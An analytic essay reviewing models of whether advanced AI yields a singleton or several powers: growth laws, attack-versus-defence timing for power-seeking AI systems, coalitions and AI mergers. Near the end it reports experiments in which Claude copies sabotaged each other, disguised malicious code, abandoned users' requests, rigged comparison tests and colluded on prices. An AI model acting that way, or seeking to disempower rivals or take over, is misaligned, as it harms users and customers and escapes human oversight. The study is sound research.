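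The capability gap between two agents can widen when improvements transfer unevenly between them. Suppose that the self-amplification numbers are 0.9 for A and 0.5 for B, with 0.4 of each improvement passing from A to B and 0.2 passing back. The largest eigenvalue is about 1.05, so both agents' improvements keep growing, and the ratio of A's improvements to B's settles at 1.37. Burtsev measures capability by the logarithm of how far the cost of research tasks has fallen, so a growing difference in capability means a growing ratio in efficiency. A would pull further ahead of B if the process continued without limit.

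Complete sharing gives a simpler case. Suppose that two agents pool all their research and each gets a fixed part of the resulting progress:

S_1' = 0.6(S_1 + S_2)^2

S_2' = 0.4(S_1 + S_2)^2

The agents' combined capability follows the growth law with p = 2, so it blows up in finite time. If they start at 10 and 1, their ratio falls from 10 to 1.52 by the time the total has grown 100-fold, and it tends to 1.5. Because the acceleration comes from their pooled capability, it can't make this ratio grow without limit. Both agents reach infinity at the same time, and neither is a ratio singleton.

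Burtsev also simulates three ways of organising AI research. Capability is measured on a scale from 0, the level of AI in 2026, to a ceiling of 1. AGI (broadly competent AI) is at 0.5 and ASI (superintelligence) is at 0.8. The table shows how many years after 2026 the first actor reaches each level.

| Scenario | Research effort | Years to AGI | Years to ASI | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
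| Closed laboratories | 1.0 | 10.4 | 16.5 | 6.1 |
| Open ecosystem | 0.8 | 9.8 | 12.6 | 2.8 |
| Global competition | 1.2 | 9.0 | 13.4 | 4.4 |

In the closed scenario, laboratories share little, and the leading one starts with a self-amplification number of exactly 1. In the open ecosystem, no actor amplifies alone, but transfers between actors are strong enough that the network as a whole does. Global competition has more effort, but transfers between blocs are weaker, less even and slower to arrive. The open ecosystem gets from AGI to ASI fastest, despite having the least effort.

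Burtsev calls all the strategic parameters illustrative, so the dates aren't forecasts. They are also little help in predicting who ends up ahead, since each is the date when the first actor crosses the threshold. The closed laboratories diverge in capability, but the ceiling on capability makes all three scenarios multipolar by the ratio definition. In the model, spreading power among several agents does not necessarily slow AI down, and may speed it up.

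A related condition applies to sectors of an economy. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, find that growth becomes explosive if advances in one research sector help the others, and higher output funds more research, by enough to overcome diminishing returns. In their simulation, fully automating software research and automating just 5% of other sectors produces a singularity within six years. The sectors aren't rival agents, but if different countries control them, explosive growth may depend on links that no single country controls.

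### Improving oneself or buying improvements

Hoffman's comparison of self-improvement with trade rests on a simple model. In *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production*, capability depends on software, which the project writes for itself, and hardware, which it buys with its earnings. In the general version, capability rises with

software^m × hardware^n

where m and n set how much each input matters. The fastest-growing project devotes a fraction m/(m + n) of its effort to software and spends the rest earning money for hardware. If m and n are equal, it splits its effort in half, whatever hardware costs.

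Hoffman finds that the split stays the same as hardware gets cheaper, but the derivation leaves out a small term. To keep hardware and software in balance as hardware gets cheaper, a project has to put somewhat more of its effort into hardware. The main result still holds that within this model, a project never does best by working only on itself.

That makes a single winner less likely only if projects can also buy the other ingredient, software. Hoffman argues that if projects share their algorithms or license them for a fee, anyone can assemble a leading AI when it is profitable, whereas a project that keeps its algorithms secret could get far ahead. The equations support this. If capability equals software^m × hardware^n and hardware has a fixed price, a project that buys only its hardware still follows the growth law, with p = 2 - 1/(m + n). When m and n are both 1, p is 1.5, so a project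 that starts ahead keeps pulling further ahead of its rivals, even though they can all buy hardware at the same price.

Under the ratio definition, access to the same hardware market is therefore not enough for a multipolar outcome, but access to the same algorithms could be, because each project's progress would then depend on everyone's discoveries.

### Close races and slow cycles

Several agents might also last because the leader has too little time to extend its lead. To turn a small lead into a large one, an AI has to complete many rounds of improvement before its rivals catch up to where it started. If training a successor takes three to six months and the nearest rival is three months behind, the leader completes at most one round in that time. That round would have to bring an enormous gain for the leader to become dominant.

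Other inputs also take time. New data centres and power stations take months or years to build, even if the AI that designs them thinks very quickly. Returns to research may also diminish. In the scaling laws that describe how language models improve with more training, each further equal reduction in error requires multiplying the resources used.

This argument is weakest where it assumes that every round requires a new training run. AI developers can improve the software around a model much faster than they can retrain the model, and future systems might learn new skills as they work. Either would let the leader fit more rounds into the same three months.

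This argument and the copying argument support different multipolar outcomes. This one implies that nobody gains a decisive strategic advantage during the race, because the leader cannot disable its rivals before they have similar AI. The capability ratio could still grow without bound afterwards. A leader that is only 40% ahead when its rivals reach the same stage might pull away over the following century if growth keeps accelerating and the agents stop copying each other.

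## Defining the outcome by attack and defence times

A lead gives control only if the leader can use it before the others can protect themselves. *The Polarity Problem*, by the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, defines the outcome only by how long attack and defence take, without any measure of capability. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS 2023) dates the draft to 23 May 2023, and it seems never to have appeared in a journal.

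They call an outcome unipolar if a single superintelligence shapes the future, and they think multipolar outcomes are probably safer. If each new AI had a 10% chance of sharing human values, a single winner would probably not share them, but about a tenth of a large population would be on humanity's side. They admit that lasting wars between superintelligences could reverse this judgment.

### The race between attack and defence

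The agents in the model are AI systems that seek power and pursue goals of their own. Each goes through a takeoff, which starts when the system comes into existence and ends when it is acting autonomously and can plan and carry out an attack or a defence. An attack is any action that permanently disempowers a target that has no completed defence. The model has four durations:

- Takeoff time, TT: how long the takeoff lasts.
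- Lag time, LT: how long after the start of the first system's takeoff the second system's takeoff starts.
- Attack time, AT: how long a system needs after takeoff to plan and carry out an attack.
- Defence time, DT: how long a system needs after takeoff to plan and carry out a defence.

In the simplest version, the leader attacks as soon as it can and the follower defends as soon as it can. Counting from the start of the leader's takeoff, the attack lands at TT + AT, and the defence is ready at LT + TT + DT. The outcome is unipolar exactly when the attack comes first:

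TT + AT < LT + TT + DT

Takeoff time is on both sides, so it cancels:

AT < LT + DT

The follower therefore survives only if its defence takes less time than the leader's attack by more than the lag. If attack and defence take equally long, the follower cannot survive any lag.

Takeoff time cancels only because both systems have the same takeoff time in the model. If the follower's takeoff lasted ten days longer, those ten days would count as extra lag. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein mention that making a system safe could slow it down, which is one reason takeoff times might differ.

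In one example, the attack time (AT) is 100, the defence time (DT) is 50 and the lag time (LT) is 51. The attack lands at 100, but the defence would not be ready until 101, so the leader wins. If a shortage of resources makes both attack and defence take 50% longer, the attack lands at 150 and the defence is ready at 126, so the follower survives. The slowdown helps the follower because defence is quicker than attack, so the difference between the two times grows from 50 to 75 while the lag stays at 51.

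Faster AI has the opposite effect. Suppose that AT is 100, DT is 50 and LT is 20. The follower survives because its defence is ready at 70, before the attack lands at 100. If both systems work ten times faster but the lag stays at 20, the attack lands at 10, before the defence is ready at 25.

### Probabilities

Nobody knows these durations, so Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein treat them as normally distributed and calculate the probability that AT is less than LT + DT. They give two examples, shown here as means with standard deviations.

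| Lag time | Attack time | Defence time | Probability of a unipolar outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 ± 3 | 6 ± 1 | 3 ± 1 | nearly 1 |
| 15 ± 3 | 30 ± 3 | 3 ± 1 | about 0.003 |

The leader wins only if LT + DT - AT is positive. The mean of this quantity is the mean of LT plus the mean of DT minus the mean of AT, and its variance is the sum of the three variances. In the first example, the mean is 57 and the standard deviation is 3.3, so zero is 17 standard deviations below the mean. In the second, the mean is -12 and the standard deviation is 4.4, so the leader wins only if the result is at least 2.75 standard deviations above the mean, which happens about 0.3% of the time.

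These answers are extreme partly because the spreads are narrow. Probably no one could know the attack time of a future AI to within 10%. If every standard deviation were half its mean, the probabilities would be about 0.97 and 0.24.

A rougher method avoids distributions. The leader is certain to win if either the lag or the defence time is longer than the attack time, so a unipolar outcome is at least as likely as either of these happening. For someone who expects a lag of months and attacks that take days, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suggest a probability of at least 92%. The other 8% covers cases where the attack time is longer than both the lag and the defence time, which could end in a unipolar or a multipolar outcome.

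They think both conditions are fairly likely to hold. They base the claim that defence is slower than attack on cybersecurity research, which suggests that attackers have the advantage when neither side invests much. Suppose that a system has 100 flaws and each side finds one at random. The attacker then has a 99% chance of finding one that the defender hasn't fixed. The chance is the same if each side finds 99 of the flaws, since the defender is safe only if both miss the same one. But a defender who finds every flaw is safe, so very large investments may favour defence.

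The lag depends on the number of projects, since more projects leave smaller gaps between them, and on whether capability grows smoothly or in jumps. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suggest that developers could also shorten defence times by fixing a system's vulnerabilities before its takeoff ends.

### Agents that choose whether to attack

A leader that could win might still not attack. In the next version of the model, the leader compares its expected utility from attacking with its utility from getting on with its other projects. If p is its probability of success, it attacks when

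p × U(victory) + (1 - p) × U(failure) > U(no attack)

For example, let victory be worth 100, not attacking 10 and a failed attack 0. The leader attacks if its probability of success, p, is above 10%. If retaliation or lost trade lowers the value of a failed attack to -80, the leader attacks only if p is above 50%. A leader that is 92% sure of success would hold back only if a failed attack were worth less than about -1,000.

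The follower's choice is simpler. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein assume that the follower loses little by defending compared with being destroyed, so it defends if it has any chance of being ready in time. They conclude that leaders will almost always attack and followers will almost always defend, unless a failed attack carries a heavy penalty.

Letting the follower attack changes little. Its attack starts one lag late, so it succeeds against a defending leader only if AT + LT is less than DT. If the leader also attacks, the leader's attack finishes first.

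That danger matters more when agents don't know who is ahead. An agent that might be the follower has less reason to attack, because its attack might come too late, and more reason to defend, because a rival might already be preparing to attack.

Suppose the rival will attack, and an agent values victory at 100, surviving alongside the rival at 80, and destruction at 0. A leader's defence is always ready in time, and a follower's is ready half the time. An agent that is sure it leads gets 100 by attacking and 80 by defending, so it attacks. An agent that thinks it is equally likely to be ahead or behind expects 50 from attacking and 60 from defending, so it defends.

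But this result holds only if a follower's defence has a real chance of being ready in time and survival is worth a good deal compared with victory. Without the first condition, defending is worth only 40 to the unsure agent, so it attacks anyway. As for the second, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein expect victory to be worth far more than coexistence. If survival is worth 10 instead of 80, the agent attacks unless it is about 95% sure that it is behind. Doubt about who is ahead does push agents towards defence, as they argue, but perhaps not enough to stop an attack.

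Adding more agents favours defence too. For a unipolar outcome, the leader has to beat every rival, so AT must be less than LT + DT for each of them. Dividing its resources between several targets may also make each attack slower. Each agent also faces more possible attackers, and under the model's assumptions, one completed defence works against all of them.

How much the extra agents help depends on how different they are. If the leader has a 92% chance against each of ten rivals, and the results are independent, its chance of beating all ten is 43%. If the rivals all have the same attack and defence times, and the leader can strike them all at once, a leader fast enough to beat the closest rival also beats the rest, since they are further behind. For this reason Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suggest making AI systems more varied, so that they don't share the same weaknesses. They also warn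 that variety could make it harder to align all the systems with human interests, and that encouraging more projects could make dangerous systems more likely.

### A defence that lasts

These extensions drop four of the model's original assumptions: that roles are fixed, that agents attack or defend automatically, that they know their positions, and that there are only two of them. Four others remain:

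- An attack succeeds if the target has not completed a defence, and fails if it has.
- There is only one round.
- Agents choose without knowing what the others have chosen.
- Agents cannot avoid conflict by bargaining.

The first two together mean that a defence, once made, holds forever. DT is therefore the time needed to become safe from everything the leader might ever do, which is much harder than fixing the flaws it could exploit today. If the leader can keep inventing new attacks, and each has a 5% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one of the first 50 succeeds is 92%. A follower that wins the first race gains time, but whether the outcome stays multipolar depends on later rounds.

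The third assumption is that the follower gets no warning of an attack. A follower that saw an attack coming would defend itself, and a leader that knew this would have less reason to attack.

The fourth is the most surprising, because war is costly and both sides would usually do better with a deal. The political scientist James Fearon gave conditions under which rational actors fight anyway, for instance when they gain by misrepresenting private information, or when they can't trust each other to keep an agreement. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think both apply here. If the follower makes concessions, the leader can accept them and still attack later. This argument would fail if AI systems could make agreements they were unable to break.

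### What a leader can do in one lag

The model does not use a capability ratio, and its results can be the opposite of those based on ratios. Suppose capability doubles every year and the follower is a week behind. The leader is then only 1.3% more capable, but if an attack takes three days and a defence takes two, the attack lands six days before the defence is ready, and the outcome is unipolar.

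If capability doubles every week and the follower lags by six months (182 days), the leader is 67 million times as capable. If an attack takes 200 days and a defence takes ten, the follower's defence is still ready eight days before the attack. A leader with that large an advantage would probably need far less than 200 days, so a large ratio may still be good evidence of a short attack time. It is weaker evidence if the follower already has something like nuclear missiles on submarines, because that defence was complete before the race began and can deter a much stronger agent even if the follower doesn't keep up in AI.

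If isolated agents share a growth law, the follower lags the leader by a fixed time. The leader is therefore the only one with each new capability for exactly that long, however large the ratio becomes. To gain lasting control, it has to do something in that time that the follower can't undo later.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein conclude from their model that the shape of the growth curve doesn't affect the outcome. They disagree with Bostrom, who argued that a takeoff favours the leader if it starts slowly and then speeds up. Under their model, the outcome in Bostrom's example of two projects six months apart depends only on whether an attack takes less than six months plus the defence time.

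That conclusion depends on attack and defence becoming possible at the same level of capability. Suppose instead that an attack requires twice as much capability as a defence, that the two take equally long, and that the follower is six months behind the leader. If capability doubles every year, the follower can begin its defence six months before the leader can begin its attack, so it survives. It would survive even if its defence took almost six months longer than the attack. If capability doubles every month, the leader can begin its attack five months before the follower can begin its defence, and the leader wins. Acceleration therefore matters, because it shortens the period in which agents can defend but can't yet attack.

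### Theft, sabotage and deterrence

A leading state may have less time to act than its rival's lag suggests. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) doubt that the first country to build AGI would gain a decisive strategic advantage. They point out that, on a numbered scale of AI capability, level 30 might dominate level 15 but not level 29. If military strength depends mainly on the number of weapons such as drones, a rival with slightly worse AI could still defend itself, at least until robots can build weapons very quickly.

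A rival could also steal the leader's model. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a scale of five security levels, of which only the highest protects against the best-funded state operations. They put AI companies at level 2 or 3 in 2025 and thought no quick fix would get them to level 4 or 5 within months.

In the attack-and-defence model, theft limits how far a follower lags behind the leader. Suppose an attack takes 30 days, a defence takes three, and a follower relying on its own research is 60 days behind. Without theft, the leader wins easily. If the follower can steal the leader's system and have it running within ten days, its defence is ready by day 13, well before the attack. The follower needs enough computing power and skill to use the stolen system, and theft would not save it from an attack that took less than 13 days.

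The follower could instead sabotage the leader, using a cyberattack or a missile strike on a data centre to delay its takeoff. If the delay were longer than the lag, the follower would be in front. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's agents can't do this because they can act only after takeoff, but states can already carry out both kinds of attack.

Dan Hendrycks and colleagues propose "mutually assured AI malfunction", in which the mere threat that rivals would sabotage any attempt might keep states from building superintelligence. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think such deterrence could slow a race but probably couldn't stop it permanently. As algorithms and chips improve, developers will need fewer large data centres, which are the easiest targets. Better security could also defeat hacking and covert sabotage, leaving only missile strikes, which risk nuclear war. And deterrence works only if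 every government believes that its rivals will act.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do not call any of these points conclusive. They also consider the objection that an intelligence explosion would create a large lead before anyone could respond. They reply that such fast progress would make humans more likely to lose control, in which case no country would have the advantage. That is a good reason for a country not to race, but it does little to make a multipolar outcome more likely, because an AI that escaped its developer's control and took over would be a singleton.

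*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls the opposing view the dominance doctrine, and describes it without endorsing it. According to this doctrine, once AI systems do nearly all AI research, the pace of progress depends on how good those systems are. The leader has the best ones, so its lead keeps growing, and even a small lead becomes impossible to close. The leader then uses its AI to develop weapons that its rivals can't match. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom the paper quotes, thinks a lead of mere months could be decisive.

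The first part of this argument does not hold in general. If agents grow exponentially at the same rate, the ratio of their capabilities stays constant. Even when the ratio grows, the follower's lag in time may not, and the follower then reaches any capability level needed for a defence one lag after the leader.

The second part is stronger because it challenges the assumption that a completed defence holds. The weapons on Amadori and colleagues' list include missile defences good enough to undermine nuclear deterrence and cyberattacks that could disable a rival's ability to retaliate. If a leader could build these within one lag, a follower's existing nuclear weapons would no longer protect it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that AI might undermine nuclear deterrence, but they think this would take a very large lead, which theft and sabotage make hard to get. The two sides mostly disagree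 about how large a lead is needed and whether rivals would let anyone reach it.

### From capability gap to chance of victory

A sharp condition such as AT < LT + DT gives the leader either certain victory or certain failure. A model can instead let the leader's chance of winning rise smoothly with its advantage. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, do this for two states that are trying to build superintelligence. If Δ is the leader's advantage in capability and both states follow the same policy, the leader's chance of winning is

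P = 1 / (1 + e^(-Δ/σ))

where σ represents technological uncertainty. With no gap, each state has a 50% chance. The leader's chance is 73% when the gap equals σ, 88% when it is twice σ and 95% when it is three times σ. As σ shrinks towards zero, the smallest lead makes victory certain.

Roussel and colleagues describe σ partly as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible. But in the formula, the two states' chances of success always add up to 100%, so one of them always succeeds. In practice, a larger σ means a given lead counts for less.

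The formula also shows how a follower can gain by taking risks. A state that races while the other pauses for safety gets a boost, worth a capability gap of 0.15 in the main example. A follower 0.15 behind would then have an even chance, compared with 18% (at σ = 0.1) if both had paused.

Winning here means building superintelligence first. The model uses a separate number for how much the winner gains over the loser, from 0 for no advantage to 1 for winner-takes-all. A high chance of coming first therefore isn't the same as a high chance of becoming a singleton.

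For conflicts between AI systems, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suggest two formulas as possible extensions of their model. One has the same form as Roussel and colleagues' and depends on the difference between the amounts of computing power that the two sides spend on the conflict. The other depends on the ratio. With capability in place of computing power, the ratio formula becomes

P = S_1^m / (S_1^m + S_2^m)

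where S_1 is the leader's capability and S_2 the follower's. The exponent m sets how decisive an advantage is, like the decisiveness parameter in Hirshleifer's model of anarchy. If m is 50, a leader that is 10% ahead wins 99% of the time. If m is 0.1, a leader that is a thousand times as capable wins only two-thirds of the time. The dominance doctrine amounts to expecting a large m, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's doubts amount to expecting a smaller one.

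The choice between a ratio and a difference can matter as much as m. In the earlier example with growth exponent p = 1/2, the ratio shrinks towards 1 while the difference keeps growing. Under the ratio formula with m = 1, the leader's chance of victory falls from 99% at the start to 54% at time 198. Under the difference formula, scaled so that a gap of 100 gives a 73% chance, the leader's chance rises from 73% to almost 100% over the same period.

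## Whether a coalition of agents prevents a singleton or becomes one

Weaker agents can combine against a leader. In *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism*, Millidge (2026) gives this as one reason to expect several lasting powers, comparing it to how states have balanced against a dominant rival. But a coalition strong enough to stop a leader might end up in charge itself, and the definitions differ on whether that coalition would count as a singleton.

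Suppose three AI systems are equally capable and all double in capability every year. They agree to put weapons, computing power and territory under a joint council, and each installs safeguards that it cannot remove and that prevent it from disobeying the council. The council is a singleton by Bostrom's definition, since it can stop any threat to itself and controls the major features of its domain. But the same world is multipolar by the ratio definition, because the ratio of capability between any two of the systems stays at 1.

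If a modeller counts all three systems as one agent, the ratio definition also gives a singleton, because there are no other agents left to outgrow. The condition then holds from the first day, without any growth. The two definitions can also pick out different singletons. If one of the three systems started to outgrow the others while its safeguards still held, it would be the singleton under the ratio definition, but the council would still be in control and so would be the singleton under the other definition.

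Bostrom allows for looser arrangements than a council. If all advanced cultures came to share the same values, those values and everyone who held them would together count as an agency, even without a formal agreement. The EA Forum entry on singletons requires only that humanity "behave roughly like a coherent agent". It is unclear how coherent the behavior must be, and anyone building a formal model would have to decide this before counting the agents in it.

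In 2005, Bostrom thought it more likely than not that life originating on Earth would eventually form a singleton. He based this partly on the long trend from hunter-gatherer bands to city-states, nation states and international bodies. He also noted that the League of Nations and the United Nations both grew out of world wars, so another catastrophe might build support for a stronger union. The trend toward larger political units is weaker evidence than it looks, because the number of sovereign states has risen greatly since 1945.

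### When a coalition beats a stronger rival

Langley's paper has two theorems about coalitions that compete with a lone agent for a shared pool of resources. Theorem 6.1 gives a condition for the lone agent to outgrow each coalition member. Theorem 6.2 gives a condition for the coalition to be first to reach T, the threshold above which growth accelerates. In the worked example, two members start at 1.0, the lone agent starts at 1.1 and T is 3. The coalition reaches T first if the resource exponent α is above about 0.64.

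To see where such a number comes from, suppose that n equal members, each with capability s, claim resources as one body. Their claim is proportional to (ns)^α, and they split what they get equally. If each member then does its own research, its capability follows

s' = n^(α-1) × s^(α+p) / D

where D is the sum of all the claims on the pool, including the rival's. The rival follows the same equation without the factor n^(α-1).

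When α is below 1, that factor is below 1 too, so joining the coalition makes each member grow more slowly relative to the rival. With α = 0.5, for example, two members at 1.0 have a joint claim of 1.41, while their separate claims would add up to 2, and larger coalitions do even worse. In the worked case with p = 0.5, the rival initially grows faster in percentage terms than either member unless α is above about 1.08.

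Dividing resources in this way fits Theorem 6.1, but it does not give the critical value of 0.64. The critical value is 0.64 if p is 0.5 and the members' combined capability grows as though it belonged to a single agent. This raises the factor in the equation to n^(α+p-1), because the members also do their research as a single agent. At α = 0.64, each member grows about 10% faster than a lone agent with the same capability, just enough to make up for the rival's head start by the time they reach a capability of 3.

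The theorems therefore seem to describe different coalitions, one that shares only resources and one that has merged. The critical value depends heavily on which coalition is assumed. The table applies four versions to the worked case, all with p = 0.5.

| How the coalition works | α needed to reach the threshold first |
|---|---|
| It merges completely, and its combined capability has to reach 3 | any |
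| It grows as one agent, but each member has to reach 3 | above 0.64 |
| Members split the resources equally and do separate research | above 1.18 |
| All the resources go to one member, which has to reach 3 | above 0.17 |

A complete merger wins at any α because it is a single agent that starts at 2.0 against a rival at 1.1. The figure of 0.64 comes from a hybrid that gives the coalition the growth of a merged agent but applies the threshold to each member separately. If α is 1, so that resources rise in proportion to capability, this hybrid reaches the threshold before the rival, while two members doing separate research lose.

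In the last version, one member stays at 1.0 and gives its share of the resources to the other. Langley's model does not allow such transfers, and the paper says its result depends on this restriction. The restriction is hard to justify for real coalitions. Two laboratories that feared a third could put all their chips into one training run, and according to the table, this works at a far lower α than splitting the chips equally. But the laboratory that gave up its chips would then depend entirely on the other's goodwill.

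### After the coalition wins

In Langley's simulations, the coalition won in 56 parameter settings, which stopped its rival from becoming a singleton. But in all 56, one of the coalition's members then became dominant, so the outcome was still a singleton.

The growth law makes this outcome almost unavoidable if the members continue separately after the threshold. Suppose one member has capability 3 and the other 2.97 when they start competing for the pool, with α = 0.64 and p = 1.3. The member that is 1% behind levels off at about 425, while the leader's capability goes to infinity. The 56 results therefore add little to the algebra.

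They also don't show that every coalition ends this way. Without noise, members that are exactly equal stay equal. If members pool their research and each take a fixed part of the progress, the ratio between them also stays bounded, as in the earlier example where two agents reached infinity together. The coalition breaks up in the model because its members share a rival and perhaps some resources, but not the research that makes them grow.

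### Why members might refuse to start

In Forethought's essay, Davidson objects that a coalition might never form if its potential members foresee that some of them could later band together against the rest. Suppose 100 people each control 1% of the world economy. If growth accelerates, a bare majority of 51 could form a trading bloc and outgrow the other 49. But 26 of the 51 could later do the same to the remaining 25, and so on. Anyone invited to join the 51 might therefore prefer that nobody form a bloc at all.

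If every bloc were a bare majority, the sequence would run 51, 26, 14, 8, 5, 3, 2. It would stop at two because neither remaining member would have a majority alone. A randomly chosen member of the original 51 would have about a 4% chance of being in the final pair.

The fear of later splits doesn't rule out every bloc, though. If people look ahead and care above all about not being left behind, a pair is safe, but a group of three isn't, because two can drop the third. A group of four is safe, since breaking away takes three people and one of those three would be the next to go. By the same reasoning, the other safe sizes up to 100 are 8, 16, 32 and 64. So 64 of the 100 could leave the other 36 behind and then stay together. Real actors aren't equal, so the exact number means little, but the example suggests that foresight might lead to larger blocs instead of preventing them all.

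Growth may also end before the coalitions stop splitting. With p = 2, the 51 would have to grow about 2,400-fold to produce 99% of output, and the 26 would then need a similar increase. A third round would bring cumulative growth to more than a billionfold. According to Davidson, the Sun emits roughly a billion times the energy that reaches Earth. If energy within the solar system limits output, people who survived the second round might be fairly safe from a third.

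Davidson has four replies of his own:

- The bloc might accept the risk. People stage coups even though a coup sets a precedent for the next one.
- A shared ideology, such as democracy, might unite the bloc, and no smaller group inside it might find an equally motivating reason to exclude the rest.
- Members might use AI to commit themselves credibly never to split.
- If the bloc is a single country, its government can stop half of the economy from breaking away.

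He finds ideology and government power the most convincing. Government power does seem convincing, but it applies only to a country that already has more than half of world output or can reach that share. Ideology looks weaker, because China and the Soviet Union shared one and still split, partly over how to interpret it.

Every reply except risk-taking also makes the bloc look more like a single agent. A government that can stop any part of the economy from leaving can prevent internal threats, which is half of what Bostrom requires. An unbreakable commitment also prevents them. A bloc that could safely outgrow the world would therefore be close to a singleton in his sense by the time it did, even if its members remained equal by the ratio definition.

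### Merging by agreement

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein assumed that AI systems would fight because a leader could accept a follower's concessions and attack anyway. The post *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost* argues that AIs will probably coordinate more easily, and on a larger scale, than humans can, for example by merging into one agent that combines their utility functions (numerical scores for how much each AI wants each outcome). A merger would avoid the problem because the leader and follower would no longer be separate agents who could break a deal.

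Suppose that two AIs would win a war with probabilities of 70% and 30%, and that a war would destroy a fifth of all resources. By fighting, the stronger AI would get 56% of the original resources on average and the weaker 24%. Any agreement that gives the stronger one between 56% and 76% is better for both. They could build a successor to carry out the agreement, then hand it control.

The successor would need a combined goal. One option is a weighted sum, wU1 + (1-w)U2, where U1 and U2 are the two AIs' utilities and w is a weight between 0 and 1. If each AI's utility is proportional to the resources devoted to its goal, this sum is greatest when all resources go to the goal with the larger weight, even if that weight is only 51%. The AIs could give the weaker one a chance by drawing lots, for example with a 70% chance that the successor serves the stronger, but the result would still be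 a singleton with only one AI's goals.

Diminishing returns make compromise possible. For example, if each AI's utility is the square root of its resources, a weight of 60% gives the stronger AI about 69% of the resources. So whether a merged agent serves both parties depends on their preferences as well as their strength.

It is unclear whether AI systems could merge their values soon. Current language models don't contain a utility function that someone could extract and add to another model's. Two systems could still negotiate the values of a successor they build together, but each would have to check that the other hadn't tampered with the successor. Coordination is also likely to improve gradually, and the agents' relative power may change in the meantime. A leader that expects to be a million times more powerful than its rival next year has little reason to merge on terms that reflect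 their current power.

### Binding without merging

Agents can also stay separate and bind themselves to commitments. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) describes two broad ways to do this. The first is to hand decisions to a central authority or rely on one to enforce contracts. The second is to use technology, such as trusted hardware and contracts that run as computer code, to make commitments without a central authority.

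Only the first clearly creates an agency at the top. Under the second, every agent might keep its own goals and resources, and obey a few rules because its hardware prevents it from breaking them. Bostrom's self-enforcing moral code shows that this arrangement could still be a singleton if the rules directed all of world society. Rules that only banned surprise attacks would not be enough to make it one.

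Most contracts also need an outside party to enforce them. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026), which develops ways for language-model agents to negotiate and carry out their own terms, raises the question of how an external authority could know what the agents had agreed, so that it could intervene correctly. For agents that trade within a country, the authority could be a court. The most powerful agents in the world have no court above them unless they create one, and a court that could overrule all of them on every important matter would be a singleton.

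*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) warns that an AI's ability to bind itself also makes extortion and brinkmanship easier and can prevent it from reversing course when the stakes are high. For example, an agent that can irrevocably commit to a treaty can use the same ability to threaten an attack unless others give in. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) adds that better cooperation among agents could harm those outside the coalition, including humans who are worse at using the technology.

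The same work suggests that agents developing AI could promise not to build systems above certain capability thresholds without adequate safeguards, as long as others do the same. In Langley's model, a promise never to cross T would cap the leader and so guarantee a multipolar outcome by the ratio definition, provided that no rival shrank towards zero. Nor would it create a singleton in Bostrom's sense, unless the body enforcing it also controlled much else.

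### Agreements between today's agents

Experiments with current models give some evidence about whether AI agents make and keep agreements. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), researchers assigned three copies of the same model to rewrite one piece of software, each in a different programming language. None of the copies knew at first that the others existed. Over four hours, they disabled each other's accounts, killed each other's programs and disguised malicious code as a rival's work.

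The older models Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 mostly ended these conflicts by force or never settled them. The newer Claude Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of runs, though in some of these one copy had first locked the others out. In several runs, the copies agreed to a tournament that compared the speed of their programs. The losers then gave up the software to the winner, although this meant abandoning what their users had asked for.

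The losers kept that agreement though nothing forced them to. But only one piece of software was at stake, and surrendering control of the world would be a far greater concession. The winner had also looked for tests that would seem neutral while favouring its own language, so even a peaceful settlement gave an advantage to the agent better at setting the terms.

The experiment is also relevant to how to count agents. Three copies of one model behaved as three rivals because they had different instructions. *How to Count AIs* (2026) makes the same point with two copies of Claude, one told to book a flight to Istanbul and the other to Copenhagen. The copies might be content if somebody books a flight, or they might fight over the destination. The paper predicts that agents unsure of each other will hedge, for example by letting a newcomer look up prices but not spend money.

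Agents can also act as one without any formal agreement. In another of Anthropic's experiments, three to eight agents competed to sell goods, each trying to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When the researchers removed every direct channel, the agents still matched each other's prices to the penny through a public list. Their customers faced something close to a single seller, although a modeller tracking each agent's capability would have counted as many as eight sellers.

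## Whether AI capability growth accelerates, and for how long

Most arguments for a ratio singleton rely on faster-than-exponential growth. Langley's paper looks for such acceleration in data up to May 2026.

### Curvature

The test takes the logarithm of a capability measure and fits a curve with a squared term:

log S = a + bt + ct^2

Exponential growth is a straight line on a log scale, so its curvature, c, is zero. A positive c means the percentage growth rate is rising, and a negative c means it is falling. For the computing power used to train leading models from 2012 to 2026, Langley finds a curvature of +0.005 (95% interval -0.010 to +0.021), which is close to a straight line.

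Langley's interval still allows very different outcomes. Under the growth law, p - 1 equals 2c divided by the square of the growth rate. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) puts the growth of training compute at about fourfold a year, a continuous rate of 1.39. At that rate, the interval is compatible with values of p from about 0.98 to 1.05, depending on the base of the logarithm. Compute would become infinite in about 14 years if p is 1.05, in about 72 years if p is 1.01, and never if p is 0.98.

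Training compute is also a poor measure of self-improvement because developers can increase it by spending more. According to Genewein and colleagues' figures, computing power per dollar grows 1.5-fold a year and hardware spending grows 2.5-fold, so spending accounts for about 70% of the growth in compute on a logarithmic scale. A straight line on that scale therefore mostly reflects steady growth in budgets.

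Langley runs the same test on five benchmarks. Score growth clearly slows on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Langley also calls the slowdown significant on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, but the interval for its curvature, -0.955 to +0.001, includes zero, so the result just misses the usual 5% standard.

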